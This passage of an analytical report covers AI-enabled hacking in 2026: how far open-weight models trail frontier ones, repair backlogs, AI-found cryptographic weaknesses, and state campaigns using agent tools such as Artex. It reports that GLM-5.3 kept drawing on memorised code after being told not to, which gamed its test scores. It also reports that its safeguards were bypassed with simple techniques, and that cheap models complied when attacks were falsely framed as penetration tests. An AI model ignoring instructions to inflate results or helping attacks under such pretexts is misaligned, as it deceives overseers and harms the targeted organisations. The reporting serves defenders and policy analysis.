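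Toner therefore wanted governments to use the buffer, since they could not make it last. They could train the operators of critical infrastructure, build frontier models' abilities into ordinary security products, and plan for recovery after a major attack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already argued that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. Toner did not claim that adapting would be enough, since the buffer might be too short, or someone might discover a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking.

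### Measuring the interval

The best test case is GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai) released in August 2026. Several groups measured how well it could hack and disagreed about how far behind it was.

On 16 October, Epoch AI published Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. It reported that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index and estimated that closed models had reached the same score six to seven months earlier. That is a narrow range for such an index, which relies mostly on tests of exploit building. When Epoch AI used a similar index in June to estimate Mythos Preview's lead over the trend, the likely range was ten months wide.

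CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, put the same model about four months behind, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Anthropic found an even smaller difference in one test. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on a software flaw in 12 percent of attempts, or about one in eight, and the American model Mythos did so in 14 percent, or about one in seven.

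*GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, a post for Anthropic by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), concluded that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived. This conclusion suited Anthropic, which sells closed models and had defended its limited release as a head start. But CAISI, which doesn't sell models, also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks.

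Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. In each, the model had to choose a route, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover from failures. It completed three of the 13 at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical set. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025, so by that measure GLM-5.3 was about eight months behind.

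The lag is shorter when measured by general ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured it from the release of the first publicly available closed model to match the best open-weight model's score on a broad index. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China, and a closed model had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

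### Why the figures differ

Part of the difference comes from the date on which the lag is measured, because the lag grows by a day every day until another strong open-weight model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its developer released it on 4 November and 93 days behind 29 days later. An average over several months is steadier, and Epoch AI put the average lag in general ability between January and May at four months.

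The estimated lag also depends on the milestone chosen. In July the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series, on the 32-step simulated company network that Mythos Preview had been the first to complete. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed 17 steps on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. That is about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February, so by this measure the lag was roughly five months. But Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack at least once in ten attempts, which put its best result less than four months behind Mythos Preview.

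Some tests are also too easy to separate the best models. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that, by Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos Preview had already come close to the maximum score, according to the research digest jc-aiwiki, so a higher score on CyberGym is weak evidence of which model would do better against a difficult target.

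A model's score may also reflect its memory of the code it is tested on. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model drew on its memory of the original code, which helped it notice what had changed. In separate tests, it kept doing this after Irregular told it not to. Pogorelec reports that closed models also use remembered code, so memory probably inflates all the models' scores. Nobody knows whether it makes the gap look larger or smaller.

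CAISI's figure of four months and Epoch AI's of six to seven months are probably both reasonable measures of slightly different things. On the evidence so far, open-weight models catch up first on short technical tasks and later on long attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes the same pattern in GLM-5.3's predecessor, which did best on self-contained problems and solved none of Irregular's longer scenarios.

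### From a benchmark to a real intrusion

Even if the lag on a test is six months, attackers may need until after October to do what the frontier model did in April. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* points out that a flaw may sit in a part of a program that the target never uses or that an outsider cannot reach. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 made progress in the firm's hardest tests, which use real systems, but had no confirmed success. Attackers also have to build tools around a new model and learn where they can trust it.

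They may also need less time, because attacking many targets does not require a frontier model. TechInformed reports that the two institutes judged Kimi K3, once directed and given network access, "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems." The group that Anthropic caught in September 2025 broke into several organisations with a model that was well behind the frontier a year later.

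Weak safeguards on open-weight models shorten the effective lag further, because a slightly weaker model that never refuses may be more useful to a criminal than the best one. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards.

Price has a similar effect. When AISI compared models on its simulated networks, a full-length run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model. An attacker could therefore make 71 runs with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. If each had a 2 percent chance of success, there would be about a 76 percent chance that at least one succeeded. This helps a criminal who can try many small companies much more than it helps a spy, because 70 failures inside one ministry's network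 would probably attract attention.

The published lags also compare models that the public can use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If so, the true frontier is further ahead, but defenders gain time only if the company lets them use the private model or tells them what it can do.

### How a lead shrinks

Chinese developers can close much of the gap by doing the same work as other developers. In the newsletter Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert attributes Kimi K3 to good execution in known areas such as data, algorithms and training environments. If he is right, a perfect defence against copying would slow these companies but not stop them.

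Falling costs mainly change who can use a capability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year or less. This matters little to state hackers, since a state can pay for a data centre, but more to small criminal groups and to anyone hoping to watch attackers by monitoring rented computers.

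Distillation, training one model on another's outputs, is harder to measure. A September advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI named six Chinese firms. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind on cyber exploits. This is plausible, since a model trained on another's answers learns little from questions the other refuses. But when security researchers at dualuse tested GLM 5.1, which Z.ai allegedly distilled from Opus 4.6, it did better than Opus on ten break-in scenarios built around flaws the researchers had found themselves. The result is a reason not to assume that a distilled model must be weaker than its source, though ten scenarios are few and the distillation is only an allegation.

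A limited release makes distillation harder, because few people can question the model. It does less against theft, since the files still sit on the company's computers. RAND's scale describes five levels of protection for them by the attacker each should keep out:

1. amateurs
2. professional hackers making opportunistic attempts
3. criminal gangs and disloyal employees
4. the routine operations of the most capable states
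5. the operations that those states treat as top priorities

The reviews that the Financial Times described in December rated OpenAI and Anthropic no higher than level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND lacked access to its systems. The objection is fair, because outsiders may have missed some defences, but it does not show that Anthropic has reached level 4. The reviews assess what a state could steal, and are not evidence that any state has stolen it.

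Stealing a model would cut the lead to almost nothing, although the thief would get only the version that existed at the time and would need many advanced chips to run it at scale.

### How the forecasts turned out

By early December, people could check most of the forecasts made since April about how quickly the capability would spread.

| Date | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic: abilities like Mythos Preview's would soon spread | Correct for building exploits, within five months |
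| June | Anthropic: many other companies would have comparable models in 6 to 12 months | Too slow for Z.ai, which needed about three; too early to judge "many" |
| June | Five Eyes agencies: months, not years | Correct |
| June | CyberScoop: an open-weight equal of Mythos Preview between October and December | Slightly too late by Anthropic's test |
| June | Threat Beat: three to five months until foreign adversaries could use such abilities at scale | A suitable model arrived in time; model tests cannot show use at scale |
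| Summer | Garbarino: China months, perhaps weeks, from matching American models | "Weeks" was wrong; CAISI still found a gap of about four months in September |
| 22 June | Dborin: the trend on one index points to no gap at all on 3 December | Wrong; the gap that day was 93 days |
| 27 August | OpenAI and over 100 others: AI-enabled attacks far more widespread in the coming months | No threshold, so no test of models can settle it |

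The forecasts that comparable capability would spread within months were right, and if anything a little cautious. But a defender choosing between a quick fix and a new control system needed to know whether "months" meant three or twelve.

The one forecast with an exact date failed, as its author expected. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) extended the trend on a single index until the gap between open and closed models disappeared. He then repeated the exercise on 18 benchmarks and found that the average lag had hardly changed, staying just under five months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the length of task a model can handle doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. That projection also calls for caution,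 because one big jump at the frontier would invalidate it and because Mozilla campaigns for open models.

### Whether restricting models buys enough time

Mythos Preview appeared on 7 April, and GLM-5.3's files became public in August. If the two are comparable, Anthropic's limited release kept this exploit-building ability from most attackers for at most about four and a half months. In the earlier invented example, a delay of that length protects 57 percent of systems, with 8 of those percentage points coming from the last two weeks. Short delays can therefore be valuable if defenders use them to install fixes.

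Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's files for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, quote Gabriel Wagner of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay. Toner supports delays of this kind and wants better forecasts of dangerous abilities. Forecasts also give defenders more time by letting them start preparing sooner.

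The argument against restriction depends on whether attackers could get comparable capability anyway. AISI had seen a similar jump in GPT-5.5 in April, so Mythos Preview was soon no longer the only model of its kind, although OpenAI could monitor its users. In June, Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued that progress in open-weight models had already settled the matter. This was premature, because the best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2, reached only step 11 of the 32-step attack on average. By September the argument was much stronger, at least against restricting Mythos Preview itself.

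Restrictions also hinder defenders. In *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, published in the South China Morning Post, Wei (2026) complained that the safeguards on American models failed the defenders during the break-in at Hugging Face, and that a Chinese model helped them instead. This is a good argument for giving defenders fewer refusals, as the trusted-access programmes try to do, but a weaker one for giving everybody the same model. AISI adds that organisations can run open-weight models privately, without sending data back to the developer. A hospital that cannot send patient records to an outside company may have good reason to want one.

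Enforcement is the biggest problem with a lasting ban. The Knight First Amendment Institute points out that controls on nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and were somewhat enforceable only because bombs need enriched uranium. A model's files can be copied at almost no cost. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban over the summer and decided against it. A ban would have deprived law-abiding American defenders of cheap tools while leaving attackers with the copies of Chinese models they already had.

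The case for restriction is therefore good when a new model is far ahead at building exploits, selected defenders can use it, and the limits last for months. It gets weaker with every comparable model that anyone can download. Restriction also gives defenders less time against China, which has capable developers of its own, than against criminals.

Frontier models have meanwhile improved. On 2 December, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten AISI's hardest simulated network. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the frontier, they will be able to do the same in the first half of 2027.

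## Autumn 2026: how much had been repaired

Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start, which helped only to the extent that they used it to make repairs. By November, enough figures had been published to estimate roughly how much they had repaired.

### From finding a flaw to removing it

One of the flaws Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that runs on billions of devices. An attacker could have used the flaw to forge the certificate that proves a website's identity and put up a fake bank site that looked genuine. wolfSSL had a patch by late May. But repairing a flaw like this takes several stages before anyone is safer, and AI speeds up the early stages most.

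Akrites, a coalition that the Linux Foundation launched in June, wrote in its open letter *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together* that finding a serious flaw in a major program used to take an expert weeks and now takes a machine minutes.

Somebody then has to check that the flaw is real and decide how serious it is. A model can reproduce a crash, but the severity depends on how people use the program. For example, whether a bug that only slows a program down is a vulnerability depends on how an attacker could reach it (Górny, *The next circle of security hell*, 2026). Anthropic relies on six outside security firms for these checks. By 8 October, its models had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and people had reviewed about 6,000 of them, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

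The finder normally reports a confirmed flaw to the software's maintainers in private. By convention, the finder publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch comes out. AI makes reports quicker to write but doesn't help the maintainers who have to read them. In the spring, several maintainers told Anthropic that they were badly short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

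AI can also write the fix, which took the systems in DARPA's competition 45 minutes on average. But a maintainer has to check that the fix works and breaks nothing else, and in May the serious flaws that Mythos Preview found took an average of two weeks to patch. Some experts warn, according to CSIS, that AI-generated code introduces new vulnerabilities more than 10 percent of the time. Anthropic's scanning product still requires a person to approve every patch, according to the company's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

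A fix often reaches a project's main code before it reaches the version that people use. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), a podcast episode about fixes that never made it into a release, Bressers says these missing fixes used to be very hard to find and are now very easy to find. Attackers can look for them too. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, so keeping the report private protects users less than it used to. He wants projects to patch and release faster.

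AI helps least with installation. Every manufacturer that built wolfSSL into a router or a medical monitor has to add the fix to its own software, and then the owner has to install the new version. A model can help test the update, but a hospital still has to find a time when it can take its monitors out of use to install it.

### What happened to Anthropic's open-source reports

Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that counts the flaws its models find in open-source programs. A message archived by Openwall (2026), which hosts security mailing lists, preserves some of the May figures.

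| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fix released | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, no fix yet | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of fixes rose more than sixfold, but the number of reported flaws still unfixed tripled. Between these dates Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers fixed about 23. At that pace, fixing the existing backlog would take nearly four years. The real time is probably shorter, since many of the reports were recent and some describe flaws that don't need fixing. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside check.

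The figure of 629 counts fixes that maintainers have released. Anthropic warns that users may not have installed them widely, and the dashboard does not show how many computers are protected.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is more critical. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counted only 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) compares the two figures. The 217 are entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger of findings, while the 629 include every reported flaw that maintainers have since fixed, even if they never answered the report. The larger figure measures repair better, but it is still only 12 percent of the flaws reported.

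The number of duplicates in the ledger jumped from 2 to 1,670 in two months. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. The jump therefore shows that Claude models often find the same flaw more than once, and it means that Anthropic had sent some maintainers the same bug twice. VulnCheck also took it as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited, but the count covers only Anthropic's own findings.

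The criticism of quality is stronger. In April, experts agreed with most of the severity ratings they checked. By late May, reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that the model considered serious, and confirmed 91 percent as real but only 62 percent as serious. Cornelißen cites a later analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 percent of flaws as serious, but maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that way.

Since October, projects have been able to sign up for reports that no human has reviewed. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service is for projects that already keep up with their serious reports. According to VulnCheck, curl's maintainers rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they received this way, accepted six as minor flaws and had yet to judge nine. Curl is unusually well checked, so other projects may benefit more from the service. On 26 October, curl's maintainers stopped accepting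 private reports of low or medium severity because they were receiving too many reports of all kinds.

VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, and doubted that the rest were much use to them. The low count is weak evidence that the rest were of little use, because the programme aims to fix flaws before attackers use them.

Cornelißen runs his own small scanning project, which checks every finding before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80 percent of its 120 reports. He has a stake in the comparison, but it makes sense that a maintainer would act sooner on a report with a clear demonstration. Anthropic's approach still produced more fixes in total, 629 against about 96, but it also created far more work for maintainers.

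### Flaws in the partners' own software

By late May, Glasswing's partners had found a separate group of more than 10,000 serious flaws, mostly in their own products. Anthropic gave no total for how many of these the partners had confirmed or fixed, or for how many customers had installed the fixes.

Some signs are encouraging. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. Microsoft broke its own record for security updates three months in a row (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*).

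Companies also repair their own code faster than volunteers can. In three weeks during the spring, customers of Anthropic's scanning product used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, or about 700 a week, which is 30 times the open-source rate. Anthropic says this is because a company fixing its own code doesn't have to wait for a volunteer or go through private disclosure. The partners have probably fixed much more than 12 percent of their flaws, but outsiders cannot check.

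Several groups have tried to reduce the volunteers' workload. Athena, a coalition of two dozen companies, merges duplicate reports and sends them to maintainers in batches. By late June it had written more than 2,000 patches for 500 projects, according to *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (SC Media, 2026). Those patches help only if the maintainers accept them. The Linux Foundation's Akrites, which has a shared response team, planned to start accepting reports in September (Poireault, 2026, *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*). In August Anthropic promised $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, but the credits pay for the use of its models, and Anthropic itself says the shortage is of people.

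### How fast attackers move and how slowly owners patch

Three security companies published figures in the autumn on how soon attackers use a flaw:

| Company | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Exploited flaws with public demonstration code | 91% attacked within 48 hours; the fastest after 35 minutes |
| Rapid7 | Exploitation of disclosed flaws | 71% began within a week |
| CrowdSec | 332 exploited flaws, late 2024 to mid-2026 | 36% attacked within a day, 63% within a week, 85% within 30 days |

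The CrowdStrike figure comes from Cerrudo's *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds* (2026), the Rapid7 figure from Pogorelec's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026), and the last row from CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026).

All three companies counted only flaws that attackers used, and attackers never use most flaws. The news report *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes* (Lagonsin, 2026) omits this condition, which makes it sound as if attackers use nine in ten of all flaws with public demonstration code. The companies' figures show instead that a defender has days to respond when attackers do want a flaw.

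AI explains only part of this speed. CrowdSec's data begin in late 2024, when few attackers had capable agents. Townsend's *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (2026) reports that Rapid7 found AI in just 8 percent of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter of 2026. But Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing how fast vulnerabilities are discovered and exploited.

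Owners are much slower. The credit-rating agency Moody's found that the median time to patch a flaw was 87 days if attackers were known to be using it and 107 days otherwise. If the same share of unpatched systems were patched each day, a median of 87 days would mean only about 5 percent were patched after a week, when most of the exploitation has already begun. Real organisations probably patch faster in the first few days, but not fast enough to close that gap.

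A median of 87 days also implies an average wait of about four months, rather than the three months used in the earlier example of a defender's lead. With the longer wait, a six-month lead protects 62 percent of systems instead of 74 percent, and the four and a half months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 protect 45 percent instead of 57 percent. Moody's data is from February and covers flaws disclosed over the previous two years, so owners may have become faster at repairing their systems since then.

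Moody's did not break its figures down by sector, but hospitals, utilities and factories are probably slower than average to patch. A hospital often can't update a scanner until the manufacturer has tested and approved the patch. A plant may wait for its next planned shutdown, which can be a year away. Some old controllers will never get a patch.

### Protecting systems that have to wait for a patch

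Defenders can reduce the danger without removing the flaw. The estimates below are rough and assume that a small water company does the work, except in the last row, where the software's maker does it.

| Measure | Time needed | Cost | Worth doing if no state attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take equipment off the public internet | Hours or days | Low | Yes |
| Require a second login check and remove unneeded permissions | Weeks | Low | Yes |
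| Rehearse recovery and keep offline backups | Weeks, then repeated every year | Low to moderate | Yes |
| Isolate pump controls from office computers | Months | Moderate | Usually |
| Rewrite software in a memory-safe language | Years | High | For the most exposed programs |

Taking a controller off the internet is the quickest way to stop attackers from reaching it and exploiting its flaws. This is less convenient for engineers, who may have to drive to the site or connect through a protected gateway. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that the number of Danfoss controllers exposed to the internet in France fell by 71 percent after a cyberattack. Many of their owners could evidently have disconnected them earlier.

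Tighter access controls protect against stolen passwords, which no patch can fix. A second login check would probably have stopped the criminals who got into Colonial Pipeline. Isolating systems limits the damage an intruder can do, although a company that needs data from its pumps every minute can't disconnect them completely.

Practising recovery is the only one of these measures that helps after the others have failed. Ukrainian engineers restored power within hours in 2015 because they could operate substations by hand. A water company can practise manual operation without new equipment, and this practice is just as useful after a flood or an ordinary software failure.

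Memory-safe languages stop a program from reading or writing parts of memory it should not touch. About two-thirds of the flaws with published CVE records on Anthropic's dashboard in November were errors of this kind. The share may be lower in software generally, because a model can easily confirm memory errors by making a program crash. Rewriting a program in one of these languages removes the whole class of flaws, but it is expensive and can introduce new mistakes. Anthropic suggests using Mythos-class models to rewrite old programs, which could reduce the cost considerably if maintainers can test the results.

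Even without any threat from states, a security measure is worth buying if it prevents more in losses from ordinary criminals than it costs. Suppose criminals have a 3 percent chance each year of causing the water company $1 million in damage, which is an expected loss of $30,000 a year. A second login check that prevents a third of such attacks would save an average of $10,000 a year and cost $5,000. A new control system costs $2 million and lasts 20 years, or $100,000 a year. Even if it prevented every attack, the yearly risk would have to exceed 10 percent to justify it on security grounds alone. The company should therefore take the cheap steps now and replace the control system early only if it believes the warnings about state attacks.

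AI tools that monitor networks and respond to intrusions are another option, though they are a poor substitute for disconnecting controllers that don't need to be online. CSIS strongly recommends these tools but acknowledges that their best results so far come from pilots and controlled settings.

### A smaller CISA

Small utilities and rural hospitals often have nobody to carry out even the cheap measures. CISA, the US agency that is supposed to help them, lost about 1,000 of its roughly 3,400 staff during 2025 through dismissals, buyouts and resignations. Even if every remaining employee worked only on public water systems, each would have more than 60 of the country's roughly 150,000 to cover.

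The June executive order gave CISA more to do for these organisations. CSIS wants CISA to also design a national system for tracking breaches and prioritising patches. A new federally funded research centre would later take over the routine data work. CSIS also wants Congress to pay for repairs at utilities, small businesses and open-source projects.

It is hard to show that CISA's loss of staff has delayed any particular repair. Large companies can manage without the agency, and it needs few people to publish general advice. The loss matters most when someone has to phone a plant operator, explain which machine is exposed and help take it offline.

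### Cryptography, where repair takes years

Replacing a weak encryption method usually takes much longer than patching a program. Both ends of a connection have to support the new method before either can drop the old one, and some devices have the old one built into a chip. A pump controller may also use a digital signature to check that an update comes from its manufacturer. If attackers learn to forge that signature, the manufacturer can't safely send a repair in the usual way, and an engineer may have to visit every site.

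HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures that would resist future quantum computers, was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. In July, Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher found an attack that effectively halved its key strength. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the work an attack takes. Halving 128 bits to 64, for example, makes an attack about 18 billion billion times easier. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Nobody had deployed HAWK, so publishing the attack put no users at risk.

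RSA, a much older method, is secure only as long as nobody can split a very large number into its two prime factors. In early November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA within weeks. One gets around older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring such keys in bulk, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026). US standards have barred the use of keys this size for new signatures since the end of 2013. Anyone still relying on them has had almost thirteen years to switch, which suggests how long the next change could take. NIST published its first quantum-resistant standards in 2024, and its draft plan that year allowed until 2035 to retire the methods they replace.

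In early December, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (relayed in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, 2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, did not announce a pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

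Publishing a weakness in a method gives everyone a reason to replace it and lets other experts check the finding. It also shows attackers how to exploit the weakness while millions of devices still use the method. Keeping the weakness secret avoids that, but people won't pay to replace something they believe is safe.

Under Rescorla's rule, the more damage secret attacks would do, the smaller the chance of rediscovery needed to justify disclosure. If secret attacks would do three times as much damage as public ones, because a spy could read messages unnoticed for years, any chance above one-quarter is enough. As capable models spread, rediscovery becomes more likely and the case for secrecy weakens.

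A compromise is to tell standards bodies and major manufacturers in confidence, set a public deadline for abandoning the method, and publish the details later. Attackers would learn from the deadline roughly where to look, but they would still have to find the attack themselves.

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she says that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. The timing supports her argument, because if others are six months behind and replacement takes ten years, a pause that kept the discovery from them for that long would cover only 5 percent of the time needed. The NSA also spies on foreign communications, so it has its own reasons to want a weakness kept secret.

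The agency's request for a pause has some merit. If AI breaks methods faster than anyone can replace them, finding more weaknesses does little to help a hospital that can manage only one replacement a decade. But a pause would also stop researchers from testing new methods before people depend on them. Without the attack on HAWK, manufacturers might have spent years building that method into their devices.

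## August to December 2026: intrusions run with freely available tools

While defenders worked through these repairs, state hacking groups began using AI agents in large campaigns. In March, Microsoft (2026) had still described attackers' use of agents as early experimentation. An August report described an automated campaign against Taiwan that used open models. In September, CyberScoop summarized a new Anthropic report on misuse as showing that AI lets small groups run state-level hacking campaigns. By the end of November, CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies in which attackers used AI agents.

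North Korean hackers, for example, had come to use AI routinely. Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026) rates the country's main hacking groups on a four-stage scale. IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026) reports that three of the eight groups are at the top stage, meaning they use AI throughout their work, and that none is still at the experimental stage. One group posed as recruiters for three fake companies in one week in June. Another produced more than 100 bait documents in August and September, dozens of them within minutes of one another.

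Most of this work is deception, which language models have been good at for years, and Microsoft concluded that people still directed the operations. But two of the North Korean groups had also begun using Artex, an AI hacking tool that anyone could download.

### Artex and its withdrawal

A Chinese security engineer released Artex on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in July. The tool was meant for penetration testing, in which an organisation attacks its own systems to find weaknesses before an intruder does. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and a team of agents plans and carries out the steps.

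Artex has no AI model of its own. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an advisory dated 13 November, says users can connect it to Claude, GPT or several Chinese models. DeepSeek's Flash models were by far the most common on the attackers' installations that researchers examined. These models were cheap and fairly capable, and they did not seem to refuse if the user called the attack a penetration test. The group that used Claude in 2025 had used a similar false pretext.

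Attackers were using Artex by August. After reports linked it to attacks on banks in South Korea and Japan, the engineer took the code down on 8 October. He said he had meant to help organisations test their own systems and denied responsibility for crimes committed with the tool.

Withdrawing Artex, a popular open-source tool, after three months did little to limit its use, because other people already had copies. In early November researchers found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed to the internet, and a paid version was on sale. Some of those panels may belong to legitimate testers, but the FBI thinks many more are hidden behind firewalls.

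### Storm-0940 and the ConnectWise attack

On 21 October Microsoft attributed a large Artex campaign to Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese government. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports that the group had been breaking into governments, aerospace and energy companies, and other organisations since September. Most attempts failed. In several that succeeded, the hackers gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing the target.

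The group also attacked through ConnectWise, an American company whose backup service had permission to access its customers' accounts. The hackers used stolen credentials for that service to make up to 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute. More than 111,000 attempts failed on 11 October alone.

Nearly 98 percent of the activity ended in a lockout response, which a system sends after blocking an account for too many failed logins. If the same share applied on 11 October, only about 2,200 of that day's failed attempts had any chance of working. Account lockout, an old and inexpensive protection, therefore stopped most of the attack, although the hackers needed only a few successes.

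It is unclear how far the group got. The FBI's advisory says the attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 ConnectWise customers. The copy in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), published six days later, says only that the attack led to attempted sign-ins at those customers. The FBI may have corrected its wording. The weaker version fits better with Microsoft's finding that most of the group's attempts failed.

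### Vapor Panda's eleven days

CrowdStrike published the most detailed account of a state-linked Artex campaign, which *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) summarises. A Chinese espionage group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda started using Artex on 17 October. Over the next 11 days, the group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, or about 18 a day. The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms companies, and American defence and semiconductor firms. CrowdStrike had never seen the group use AI before.

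CrowdStrike confirmed that the hackers got inside nine of the organisations and installed a backdoor, a hidden program that lets an intruder return. That is a success rate of less than 5 percent, though CrowdStrike may have missed other break-ins. A low rate matters less when attackers can easily try many targets. A team that could attack only 30 organisations, about as many as GTG-1002 targeted, would need a 30 percent success rate to get into nine.

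The agents ran mostly on DeepSeek and partly on a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. In one intrusion, the planning agents alone read about 1.4 billion tokens. That would have cost $35,000 at Mythos Preview's list price of $25 per million tokens, which helps explain why attackers prefer cheap models.

A human operator still chose the targets and gave the agents instructions in Chinese at decision points. In the intrusion at one Greek government body, the operator supplied digital keys from a 2022 copy of the mail server's directory. The organisation had probably never replaced those keys, and the agent used them to read staff email. It then reached the internal network using another key, which the operator said came from a 2024 leak, and connection settings it found in the email.

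The security firm Kaspersky described a smaller campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. It allows a rough comparison of people and agents working on the same network. The attackers broke in by hand, spent about a day looking around and then did nothing for two weeks. After they installed an agent, it mapped the network in about five hours. A few days later, the agent spread to other machines, collected passwords and copied a database in less than an hour.

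These attackers used a different tool, CyberStrikeAI, and Kaspersky did not link them to a known group. They wrote comments in Chinese and mostly restarted their server during business hours. They probably spoke Chinese, but this evidence does not show that they worked for the state.

### Who else used the tool

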